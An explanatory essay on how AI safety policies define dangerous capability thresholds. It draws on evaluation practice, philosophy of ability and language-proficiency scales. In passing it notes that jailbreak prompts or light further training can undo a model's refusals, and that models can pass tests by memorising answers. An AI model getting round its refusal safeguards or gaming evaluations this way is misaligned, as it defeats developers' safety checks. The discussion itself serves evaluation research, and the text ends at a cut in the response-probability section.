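# Defining dangerous capability thresholds in AI evaluations: reliable mastery or some real-world use

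## What a capability threshold is and what its wording leaves open

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model calls for stronger safeguards or some other action. AI developers publish these thresholds in their safety policies. Most concern abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or automating the research that produces better AI models. Action is called for when a model is found to have reached a threshold, or when its developer can no longer rule this out. The developer might then guard the model's files more closely, limit who may use the model, filter its answers, or pause its development until the safeguards are ready.

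Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." He calls X a "tripwire capability". In his main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must hold the model back until it can.

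Karnofsky favours the promise partly because people who disagree about the future can agree on it. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year can expect safeguards then, and someone who thinks it will never arrive has to do little beyond testing for it. But their agreement holds only if both would recognise X when it arrived, and they might not.

The problem is easier to see with an ability that worries nobody. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model "can repair faults in large programs".

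### Where the thresholds come from

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have joined since. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

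Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine of the twelve: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. There seems to be no newer count, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still relied on this one in July 2026. But the policies have changed since the count. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, for instance, no longer has a category for cyberattacks. The count also uses the term "capability threshold" fairly broadly. It includes Meta, whose policy starts from harmful outcomes and the scenarios that would lead to them rather than from capabilities alone, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Risk Thresholds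 for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

Developers could have tied their promises to something other than capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold. The Forum agrees that risk thresholds relate most directly to what people care about, but says nobody can yet estimate such risks well. Capability thresholds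 became the usual compromise, though the brief lists how to determine that a model has crossed one among the questions still open.

Legislators have begun to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, define in it their thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and comply with it. Breaking the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company could one day have to defend in court how it interpreted the word "can" in a threshold.

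### The written threshold, the tests and the decision

People discussing whether a model has "crossed a threshold" tend to conflate three things: the sentence in the policy that defines the threshold, the tests that stand in for that sentence, and the decision by a person or committee that the model meets the definition.

The tests for a threshold can differ greatly from what its wording describes. Karnofsky describes the experiment that would settle his weapons example. Determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise would get basic equipment, a moderate budget and the AI model, and would be told to produce and release a particular weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. The experiment would show whether the people with the model succeeded "a reasonably high percentage of the time" and did better than the control group. Nobody can run it, since it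 would involve making and releasing the weapon, so testers use approximations. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out at which steps advice helps most, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Such questions were the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote.

A question-and-answer test is much easier than the task it stands for, so a model that does badly on it would probably make a poor adviser, but one that does well may or may not make a good one. In a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals* (2024), Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said that the link between her company's tests and the dangers they were meant to track was "very rough", and that none of the tests was yet hard enough to justify radical action. For cyberattacks, her team used puzzles designed mainly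 for entertainment and training. Tests have advanced since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts guided, still describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not by themselves reliably predict what a model will do in the real world.

The harmless example has the same gap. No one can try a model on every fault in every large program, so the developer picks, say, 100 faults from a dozen well-known programs and decides that a repair counts if the program then passes its own checks. Choosing concrete tasks and success conditions in this way is called operationalising the capability. Another team might get a different score by picking older programs or by requiring repairs that an experienced engineer would accept. If repaired versions of the chosen programs were already on the public web, the model may have memorised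 them.

Because the tests are easier than the real task, Karnofsky recommends that developers leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. Several developers did something close to this when, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. But outsiders often struggle to see how a company gets from scores to a decision. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to serious steps like pausing development, and little clarity about who has the final word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that five large developers have fuller frameworks, but that these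 still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

Better tests would narrow the gap between test and reality. They would not tell anyone what the written sentence means.

### Four things that "can" leaves open

Suppose, then, that the tests have no flaws. The developer gives its model ten attempts at each of the 100 faults. (All figures here are invented.) Working alone, from a single prompt and without tools, the model repairs 30 of the faults on all ten attempts, another 40 on exactly three attempts, and the remaining 30 on none. That makes 420 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 42%. Can the model repair faults in large programs?

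The sentence does not specify how many of the tasks in the domain the model has to manage. "Faults in large programs" covers crashes, wrong calculations, slow memory leaks and more, and a model might handle every crash but no leaks. The promise could be about all kinds of fault, most of them, or some. Real thresholds occasionally address this, as when OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks refers to "many" critical systems, though it doesn't give a number.

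The success rate is a separate quantity, the share of attempts at a task that succeed under stated conditions. A single average score mixes it with the number of tasks a model can do, so the two are easy to confuse. A model that always repaired 42 of 100 faults and never the other 58 would score 42%, and so would one that repaired each fault 42% of the time. An engineer could leave those 42 repairs to the first model without checking them, but would have to check everything the second one did. Published thresholds seldom state a rate. Jackson and colleagues found that companies' thresholds for cyberattacks generally lack explicit probabilities and work as yes-or-no cut-offs, although models' behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Even Karnofsky, whose ideal experiment specifies the participants, the equipment and the control group, asks only for a "reasonably high" percentage.

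Test conditions matter just as much. If the same model can run the program, read the error messages and use ten times as much computation, it repairs 60 faults on every attempt, 30 on three attempts in ten, and 10 never, which gives an overall success rate of 69%. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Phuong reported that a few weeks of elicitation improved her team's results by about another 30%. METR warns that without a dedicated elicitation effort, tests may seriously underestimate a model's capabilities, and OpenAI's policy accordingly treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Someone still has to decide how much effort is enough. Anthropic's earlier policy sensibly tied it to the resources of a realistic attacker, but those resources then have to be estimated.

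The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes these three variables in its definition of capabilities: the tasks that something can perform and "how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". The definition does not mention the user. A model may work alone, with a novice or with an expert, and Jackson and colleagues complain that thresholds often leave unclear which of these the developer has in mind. Companies that do name a user differ on which one. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, while Microsoft's levels run from low-skilled people to well-resourced experts.

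When a person uses the model, the relevant quantity is often uplift, which is how much more the person achieves with the model than with the other means available. For example, if novices repair 5% of the faults with a search engine and 45% with the new model, while experts go from 80% to 85%, the model adds 40 percentage points for novices and 5 for experts, even though the experts still repair far more faults. Uplift also depends on what counts as "other means". If novices already repaired 38% with last year's model, the new one adds only 7 points. Jackson and colleagues object to comparisons with earlier AI models because a series of small, acceptable increases can add up to a large increase that is unacceptable.

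All of these results can sit side by side in one test report, and the sentence "the model can repair faults in large programs" comes out true or false depending on how one reads it:

| Reading of "can repair faults in large programs" | Result | True? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs every fault on every attempt, with tools | 60 of 100 faults | No |
| Repairs most faults more often than not, without tools | 30 of 100 faults | No |
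| Repairs most faults more often than not, with tools | 60 of 100 faults | Yes |
| Repairs most faults at least once in ten attempts, without tools | 70 of 100 faults | Yes |
| Enables novices to repair most faults | 45% | No |
| Adds at least 20 points for novices, compared with a search engine | 5% to 45% | Yes |
| Adds at least 20 points for novices, compared with last year's model | 38% to 45% | No |
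| Adds at least 20 points for experts, compared with a search engine | 80% to 85% | No |

Two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the developer must now apply its safeguards. More testing would not settle the disagreement. The qualifiers that companies often add, such as "meaningful" or "significant", would not settle it either unless someone defines them.

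### Three definitions

There are three broad ways to define when a model has a capability. A reliable-mastery definition requires the model to succeed consistently across the tasks and conditions of the domain. A some-use definition requires only that it succeed often enough to be of real use to someone in some realistic setting. A harm-based definition sets the required success rate according to the expected harm from successes at that rate.

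On the invented figures, the model does not reach the threshold under the reliable-mastery definition, because it never repairs 10 of the 100 faults, even with tools. It does reach the threshold under the some-use definition, because its help to novices is enough by itself. The example cannot illustrate the harm-based definition, because a repaired program hurts nobody. For a dangerous capability, the developer would also need to know how many attempts people would make and how much damage each success would do. Anterola and colleagues multiply these two numbers by the success rate in their calculations, but no test of the model can supply them.

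## What it means for a model to have a capability

Philosophers debated what "can" means long before AI safety policies used the word. They were mostly concerned with people, and asked what makes it true that someone is able to swim or could have acted differently. Much of this debate, including its counterexamples, also applies to AI. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* draws on it to define capability for language models, the AI models that produce text. The definition combines two older accounts of ability, both of which have well-known problems.

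### Ability as possible success

If someone is able to do something, it must be possible for them to do it. One of the older accounts defines ability as this possibility alone. The philosopher Anthony Kenny begins *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* with a quotation in which "Jones can speak German" just means that it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German.

"Possible" needs some limit, since in a loose sense almost anybody can speak German, given a few years of lessons. The philosopher David Lewis (1976) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977) let the context set the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates this with Jane, whose bicycle someone has stolen. "Jane can ride her bike" is true in a conversation about her skills, because she is physically able to ride it, but false in one about how she will get home tonight, because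 the bike is gone. In general, someone can do a thing if they do it in at least one possible situation that meets a condition C, and C varies with what the speakers care about.

Suppose C is "working with tools, at most ten attempts". The model in the repair example can then repair 90 of the 100 faults, because it repairs each of those 90 at least once. Thirty of them count even though the model fails on them seven times in ten.

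On this account, even a lucky success shows ability. Kenny imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life. Because he hit it, hitting it was possible, so the account implies that he was able to do it. Kenny thought this was wrong, because the man could not do it again.

Harding and Sharadin describe a more extreme case, a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a real language model has written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing any given text of 100 tokens is 1 in 50,000^100, or about 1 in 10^470. Because that chance isn't zero, there is some possible situation in which UNIFORM explains how to make a weapon, yet nobody would put safeguards around it. Harding and Sharadin conclude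 that UNIFORM has very few abilities.

A defender of the account could tighten C to exclude flukes. According to the Encyclopedia, some philosophers doubt that any choice of C would do this, because a success can be possible without being under the person's control. Kenny's second objection does not depend on rare events. I can give you a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but I can't give you a red one on request, and I can't give you a black one on request. The possibility account implies that I can do at least one of the two, because in any situation where I draw a red or black card, I draw a red one or I draw a black one.

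Models can often reliably complete at least one of a set of tasks without being able to reliably complete any particular one. For example, if a model repairs each of ten faults on 30% of attempts, and it tries each fault once, the probability that it repairs at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent.

Some philosophers have responded by requiring the agent to succeed reliably enough across a set of possible situations close to the actual one, rather than in just one possible situation. This handles the dart and card examples, but it leaves open how reliable the agent must be.

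### Is the lucky player really unable?

Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, points out that once a terrible darts player has hit the bullseye, you can hardly deny that he was able to hit it on that throw. Matthew Mandelkern observes that this conflicts with a thought that seems equally compelling, that ability requires control. *Ability, control, and chance*, an essay on the same puzzle, offers one solution: "able" has a weak reading and a strong one, and only the strong reading requires robustness or control. Harding and Sharadin likewise accept that there is a sense in which a model must have been capable of whatever it just did, but they don't think it is the sense that matters to people who evaluate models.

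For thresholds, having a capability should probably mean being able to succeed reliably. After a player makes a particular throw, it is natural to say that they were able to make it, even if nobody would have said so beforehand. But a developer deciding on safeguards is considering attempts that people have yet to make, and needs to know how likely those are to succeed.

A single past success can still be good evidence about future ones, depending on the task. A guess at a whole number from 50 to 60 will be right one time in eleven, but nobody writes a working program of several hundred lines by guessing. A model that has written one even once can't have done so by UNIFORM's kind of luck, although it may have copied the program from its training data, or may well fail on the next nine attempts.

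### General and specific ability

Philosophers say that a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires that everything she needs is in place. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, finds broad agreement in the literature that temporary obstacles, such as a missing racquet or a broken leg, do not take away a general ability. But a general ability does require success across a range of situations, so typing sixty words a minute once by a fluke is not enough for a typist to have the ability to type at that speed.

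The same distinction applies to a model behind a content filter, a separate program that blocks harmful answers before the user sees them. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter. The model and filter together lack the ability to give harmful advice, although the model alone still has it. In their terms, the model keeps the generic ability but lacks a "deployment-specific" one.

Whether a threshold refers to the general or the specific ability makes a large practical difference. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the filter, so a developer that worries about theft has to assess the general ability. A threshold that calls for filters would also be circular if it referred to the specific ability, because installing a good filter would bring the model back under the threshold, and the developer would no longer have to keep the filter.

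General abilities can still be narrow. The Encyclopedia describes a player who can serve only on a well-kept court with little wind and no distractions. Her ability is general because she has it even when she is at home in bed, but she could exercise it in few conditions. A model that succeeds only with one peculiar prompt is similar. Whether such a model "can" do the task is a question about test conditions, separate from how often it succeeds when the conditions are right.

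### Competence and performance

It is risky to infer an ability from a success, which may be luck, or the lack of an ability from a failure. Harding and Sharadin's recurring example is Kevin, an expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get one wrong because he is distracted or the light is poor, but he hasn't lost his skill. In 1965, Noam Chomsky similarly distinguished a speaker's competence, which is what they know about their language, from their performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion, including any slips.

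A language model's performance varies a great deal with conditions that have little to do with the task. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt often raises a model's score, as does telling it to reason step by step. Researchers got much better results on one set of abstract puzzles just by changing how they split the text into tokens. A "jailbreak" prompt can get a model to answer a question it would normally refuse. Harding and Sharadin say that in all these cases the tester has changed how they elicit the capability, while the capability has stayed the same.

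If a model has a capability whenever some prompt makes it succeed, claims of inability are hard to support, because an untried prompt might still work. A tester could also produce a success by putting the answer in the prompt. A definition of capability therefore has to allow unusual conditions but exclude those that do the task for the model.

### What someone would do if they tried

On the second of the older accounts, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Versions of this account go back to Hume. It correctly classes the hopeless darts player as unable to hit his target, because he usually misses when he tries.

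One counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she is surely able to sink such putts. In another, from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one.

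On Jaster's view, a person has the ability to do something if they do it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. A golfer can therefore miss a putt and still have the ability to make it. Her view also makes it easy to explain how abilities come in degrees, which is hard to do on the two older accounts. A forecaster who is right nine times in ten is better at predicting the weather than a colleague who is right half the time. Storrs-Fox notes that prominent work on ability has ignored its degrees, and uses the word "fallible" for abilities that are less than perfectly reliable. Nearly all interesting abilities are fallible, including those of AI models.

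It may seem odd to speak of a language model intending or trying. Jaster has a version of her account for abilities that involve no intention, such as digesting or hearing. In that version, the relevant situations are those with a suitable trigger, such as food or a sound. A prompt could perhaps be the trigger for a model. But a prompt that asks for a sum doesn't guarantee that the model's answer has anything to do with adding, and Harding and Sharadin want a definition that accounts for this.

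### Harding and Sharadin's definition

They first define "the model" as only the trained mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token. They treat the prompt's wording, the method of picking a token from the scores, and any tools or filters around the model as conditions of the test. They admit that this is largely a convention. They would rather treat a complicated system of many linked calls to a model as a new model.

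On their definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions in which the following reliably holds: whenever the best explanation of an output is that it is directed at the task, the output succeeds. They use "trying" as shorthand for outputs directed at the task and do not insist that a model really tries. To apply the definition, a tester would go through these steps:

1. Choose the tasks and success conditions that are to stand for the capability, and generate many questions from them.
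2. Run the questions under several different sets of conditions.
3. Check each output, with a test registered in advance, for whether it is directed at the task. Throw away the outputs that are not.
4. See how often the remaining outputs succeed under each set of conditions. If they succeed reliably under at least one set, the model has the capability.

In the first step, Kevin might inspect some genuine and some forged vases. If they are all from the Yuan dynasty, we can use his results to judge how well he spots Ming forgeries only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike. The second step accounts for the bad light and the badly chosen prompt.

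The third step is the unusual one. To check an output, the tester changes the input and looks at what happens. The output should change when the tester makes a change that matters to the task, and should stay the same when the change does not matter. Harding and Sharadin's example is addition. A model receives the question "What is 23 + 34?" in three different prompts, and each time the answer is 57, which is correct. This is what one would expect to see on changing the question:

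| Prompt | Answer after changing 23 to 24 | Answer after changing "+" to "plus" | Directed at adding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The question, after an instruction to output 57 whatever the user asks | 57 | 57 | No |
| The question, after an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No |

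Only the first answer is evidence that the model can add. The tester has to choose the changes carefully. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33, for example, leaves the sum at 57, so even a model that adds perfectly would give the same answer.

An output can pass this check and still be wrong, as when a model works on the sum but makes a mistake, so the fourth step is necessary. If the tester discarded nearly all the questions in the third step, Harding and Sharadin advise caution, since a high success rate on the few that remain is weak evidence.

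Under their definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, however odd.

### Memorised answers and other coincidences

The check in the third step is meant to catch successes that come from something other than the capability. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and remembers their labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, which works in this collection because the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Testing him on vases he hasn't seen, including a shabby but genuine Ming, would reveal either problem.

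Language models can score well on a test by using shortcuts or by memorising the questions. BERT, an early one, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 did well on a standard set of questions about cause and effect, but researchers found that it had largely memorised the set.

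The check is easiest when a task has a short correct answer. In translation, any change to the input may require a different output, so no change is irrelevant. Program repair poses a similar problem, because if the tester renames a variable, a correct repair must use the new name. Harding and Sharadin add that it is unclear how much testers must reword a question to rule out memorisation. They also accept that behaviour may never fully show what an output is directed at, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

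Discarding these successes is also harder to justify when the capability is dangerous, because a working attack reproduced from training data is as effective as one the model devised. Harding and Sharadin's distinction between specific and general abilities partly covers this case. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who only ever shows him vases he has already seen, he has the specific ability to spot forgeries there, though he lacks the general one. Similarly, a model that has memorised one attack has a specific ability against targets on which that attack still works. It would be a mistake either to infer a broad capability from this success or to dismiss it as a coincidence. Whether the model adds much danger then depends on how easily an attacker could have found the same text elsewhere.

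### Models that refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, usually by rewarding answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly affects how often a model tries to do a harmful task, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. They mention that a little further training, or a suitable prompt, undoes much of the effect.

So it matters whether testers calculate the success rate over all requests or only over those the model attempts. Suppose that testers make 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 900 of them. It attempts the other 100 and gives working advice in 80 cases, so it succeeds on 8% of requests and 80% of attempts. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the 80% bears on the model's capability. The 8% describes its propensity to help, which they think testers should also report. A developer that cited the 8% as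 a sign of weak capability would be mistaking refusals for inability.

If refusal training worked perfectly, the model would be like the man with the red sweets. It might produce hate speech if it tried, but no prompt could get it to try. Harding and Sharadin feel that such a model has lost the ability, which is a problem for their definition, although they are unsure whether "it would if it tried" even has a truth value for a model like that. They say they could borrow an amendment from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016). Under this amendment, a person is able to do a thing if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces a text that carries it out. That may well be the best measure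 possible, but someone must still decide how high the probability has to be.

Harding and Sharadin point out another gap in their definition. It covers what a model can do, but many thresholds concern what people can do with the model. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with the help of a model that cannot create it by itself. They leave such cases to a separate paper.

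### When any success is a concern

In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin relax their demand for reliability. People may be concerned if a model shows certain harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, in even one situation, so, they write, "the threshold for reliability will depend on the capability at issue".

Taken literally, this comes close to the possibility account, but the check for coincidence still excludes UNIFORM. Although UNIFORM will eventually produce hate speech, its outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. A model that responds to the request and succeeds once in fifty attempts would pass the check. So one can lower the required success rate a long way without counting pure luck as a capability.

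This may make having a capability depend partly on what is at stake. One model might write a decent sonnet on 2% of attempts, and another might successfully plan an attack on 2% of attempts. If the stakes are part of the definition, the second model has its capability and the first lacks it, despite their identical success rates. The Encyclopedia mentions a general worry about such accounts, which is that it seems implausible for an agent's abilities to depend on the interests of the people discussing them. A stranger result is that the second model would lose its capability if a new vaccine made the attack harmless, even though the model itself had not changed.

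A model's success rate under given conditions is a fact about the model. The rate at which people should act depends on the stakes, so it seems better to keep the two separate. The safeguards could be the same either way, but the reports would be clearer. When a developer announces that its model "does not have" a capability, outsiders need to know whether the developer found a low success rate or found a moderate one and judged the harm tolerable.

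### Stated inputs and internal mechanisms

AI researchers have also proposed replacing the yes-or-no question with three possible claims: that a capability is absent from a model, partly present, or robustly present. In the repair example, the capability would be partly present. Making these claims precise requires specifying what is present, and there are at least two ways to do that.

One way to define a capability is to compare the model, f, with a function g that does the task perfectly, over a stated set of inputs A. The model has the capability on A if f|_A ≈ g. For example, a model might add correctly for all pairs of numbers below 1,000 but make mistakes on longer ones. "The model can add" is then too vague to be true or false, while "the model can add numbers below 1,000" is true. A capability claim therefore needs a stated scope, which thresholds often leave out. Testers can only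 try a sample of A, so they also need an argument that the model behaves the same way on the rest.

The other way is to look for a mechanism. A model would have the capability to add if part of its network carries out addition, even if that part is inactive when someone asks for a sum. This could reveal a dangerous ability that refusal training has suppressed but a little more training would restore. But it requires finding the right part of the network, which is difficult in a large model.

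Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, try a check much like Harding and Sharadin's inside the networks of BERT and RoBERTa, two small, old models. They gave the models 14 kinds of fill-in-the-blank task about word meanings, such as naming the category that a laser belongs to ("device"). They then altered the models' internal states to change the information about one type of relation between words, such as "is a kind of" or "is part of". If a model names categories competently, its answer should change when the researchers disturb its information about categories, but not when they disturb one of the other 13 relations. Davies and colleagues say that the method, which yields a competence score between 0 and 1, explains important patterns in the models' behaviour.

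### The missing success rate

These accounts define ability differently, but they agree on several points that matter for thresholds. A model can have a capability and still fail once, and a single success that could have been a fluke does not show that it has the capability in any sense that would interest a tester. Every account except the barest possibility account also requires success to be repeatable to some degree.

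Nobody specifies what degree of success a capability requires. Jaster requires a "sufficient" proportion of successes, Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, and the sign ≈ in the formula above could stand for any degree of closeness. It is hard to see how a general account could be more precise, because ordinary standards vary so much. A success rate of three in ten is very good for a baseball hitter but far too low for a pilot to count as able to land a plane.

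When a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, defining a capability involves choosing two numbers. One could say that the model has the capability if its success rate is at least p on at least a share q of the tasks. The repair model with tools always succeeds on 60 of the 100 faults and succeeds 30% of the time on another 30. If q is 80%, the model has the capability when p is 30%, because 90 faults qualify, but not when p is 31%, because only 60 do. Harding and Sharadin speak of reliability "across queries" and do not separate the two numbers.

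The reliable-mastery definition and the some-use definition are both compatible with nearly everything in these accounts, so any threshold for p has to be justified on other grounds. The meaning of "can" doesn't require a p of 95%, since people can do many things that they sometimes fail at. Setting the threshold at 2% doesn't make every lucky accident a capability, because the check for coincidence is separate from the success rate.

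## How language tests decide who can speak a language

Speakers of a language get through some conversations and fail in others, so organisations that certify them have long had to choose what success rate earns a certificate, or find ways around choosing one. AI researchers have borrowed from linguistics before, as Davies and colleagues did with the distinction between competence and performance. Comparing capability thresholds with language certificates doesn't seem to be established in writing about AI, but it is useful because the testing bodies have published their rules and the rules differ.

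Anna, an invented pilot, learned French as an adult. She reads French newspapers easily and follows most of what people tell her. She can order a meal, describe her job and usually tell a story about last week, though she sometimes makes mistakes with the past tense. Her accent often makes her hard to follow, but listeners understand her in the end. A friend planning a trip to Lyon with her would say she speaks French, while a court that needed an interpreter would say she doesn't, and both would be using the word "speak" correctly.

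### Knowing a language and using it

Chomsky's account of competence concerned what an ideal speaker knows about the language, above all its grammar. In *On Communicative Competence* (1972), the anthropologist and linguist Dell Hymes replied that someone could know all of this and still be unable to communicate. He imagined a child who had mastered the grammar but might say any sentence at any moment. Hymes wrote that "there are rules of use without which the rules of grammar would be useless." The child's sentences would be better than those of UNIFORM, the program that picks words at random, but they would still have nothing to do with what anyone had just asked.

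Hymes argued that knowing a language includes knowing whether a sentence suits the occasion, as well as whether it is grammatical. Greeting a judge with "all right, mate?" is grammatical but unsuitable. Hymes called this wider ability communicative competence.

Michael Canale and Merrill Swain (1980) turned the idea into a framework for teachers and testers in *Theoretical Bases of Communicative Approaches to Second Language Teaching and Testing*. They divided communicative competence into grammatical competence, sociolinguistic competence (using language that fits the situation) and strategic competence (what speakers do when they get into difficulty). A learner who has forgotten the French for "corkscrew" would fail that item on a vocabulary test, but can still get a corkscrew by asking for the thing that opens wine bottles.

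AI testers face a similar choice when a model can fix its faulty program after reading the error message. Most people who use a model to write programs will let it do this, so a score that counts the corrected version is usually the better guide to what the model can do for them.

Canale and Swain's framework broadens what a test should cover. It does not specify how well a speaker must do in each part, or whether a large vocabulary can make up for poor pronunciation. Three widely used scales handle these questions differently.

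### Three scales for three purposes

The Council of Europe published the *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* in 2001 to give schools, examiners and employers across Europe a common way to describe what learners can do. It defines six levels, from A1 to C2, with statements that begin with "can". Even at A1, the lowest level, a speaker can introduce themselves and answer simple questions about where they live, provided the other person talks slowly and clearly and is prepared to help.

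That proviso is part of the definition, so an A1 rating does not imply that the speaker could manage the same exchange with an impatient stranger on a bad telephone line. The Framework also describes listening, reading, speaking and writing separately, so a person can be at B2 in reading and A2 in speaking. Anna would get an uneven profile like this, and a school or employer could look at whichever skills mattered to it.

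The oral interview of ACTFL, an American association of language teachers, rates general speaking ability and sets a stricter standard. Under the *ACTFL Proficiency Guidelines* (2012), a speaker reaches a main level, such as Intermediate or Advanced, by sustaining the performance that level requires. The interviewer considers which tasks the speaker can carry out, in which contexts, how accurately, and whether in single words, sentences or connected paragraphs. Strength on one criterion does not make up for weakness on another.

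The interviewer first finds a level at which the speaker is comfortable, then sets tasks from the level above until the speaker's language breaks down. Someone might talk easily about daily life but fall back on short, disconnected sentences when asked to tell a story in the past tense. The interview therefore establishes both a floor and a ceiling. A test that a candidate passes easily establishes only a floor, as does one on which an AI model scores close to 100%.

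Anna can usually tell a story in the past tense, which is an Advanced task, but she can't keep it up. Her rating would probably be Intermediate High, the label for speakers who do much of what the Advanced level requires but cannot sustain it. ACTFL therefore records her partial success at the higher level without rating her Advanced.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets language standards for pilots and air traffic controllers for safety reasons, and leaves its member states to ensure that candidates are tested against them. In the second edition of its manual on these requirements, ICAO (2010) traces them to several accidents and incidents in which poor language proficiency was a cause or a contributing factor. Its Assembly asked for stronger rules in 1998, and its Council adopted them in 2003. The main concern is English, but the requirements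 also apply to other languages used on the radio, so a candidate might take the test in French.

Pilots and controllers mostly talk in set phrases, which a candidate could learn by heart. They are supposed to use ordinary language only when no set phrase will do, usually because something unusual has happened. ICAO therefore defines language proficiency in terms of spontaneous communication. A candidate who knew only the set phrases would be like a model that has memorised the answers to a test.

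Assessors rate each candidate from 1 to 6 on pronunciation, grammatical structure, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction. The lowest of the six ratings becomes the overall rating, and ICAO treats Level 4 as the minimum for operations. Suppose Anna gets a 5 on everything except pronunciation, where she gets a 3. Her average is almost 4.7, but her overall rating is 3 and she fails. The rule makes sense for radio traffic, because a pilot's large vocabulary doesn't help a controller who can't make out the words.

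| Scale | Main purpose | What it requires | Anna's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common European Framework | Describing what learners can do | A match with the "can do" statements, separately for each skill | High in reading, lower in speaking |
| ACTFL interview | Rating general speaking ability | Sustained performance on all criteria of the level | Intermediate High |
| ICAO scale | Licensing pilots and controllers | At least Level 4 on each of six skills | Level 3, a fail |

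The lower levels of the European scale are close to a some-use definition of ability, while the ACTFL rule is close to a reliable-mastery definition. The ICAO scale sets a minimum for every component but doesn't demand perfection in any of them. An accent "almost never" interferes with ease of understanding at Level 6, "rarely" does so at Level 5, and sometimes does so at Level 4, which is still a pass. The passing standard allows for some failures even though lives depend on the result, perhaps because a pilot who isn't understood can usually repeat the message.

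ICAO also recommends retesting speakers at Level 4 at least every three years and those at Level 5 at least every six, because people lose a language they don't use. Experts are exempt. A model's weights stay the same, but it may still need retesting because users may have found better ways of getting results from it.

None of the three scales defines "can", "sustain" or "rarely" as a percentage. Trained assessors develop a shared sense of these words, which may be good enough for assessing one candidate in conversation, but national surveys that sort thousands of people with written tasks need a percentage.

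### Response probability

Testers say a person can do a task if their chance of success reaches a set level, called the response probability. At a response probability of 80%, someone "can" write a letter of complaint if they would succeed in at least four of five such tasks.

Testers usually relate a person's chance of success to their ability with a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

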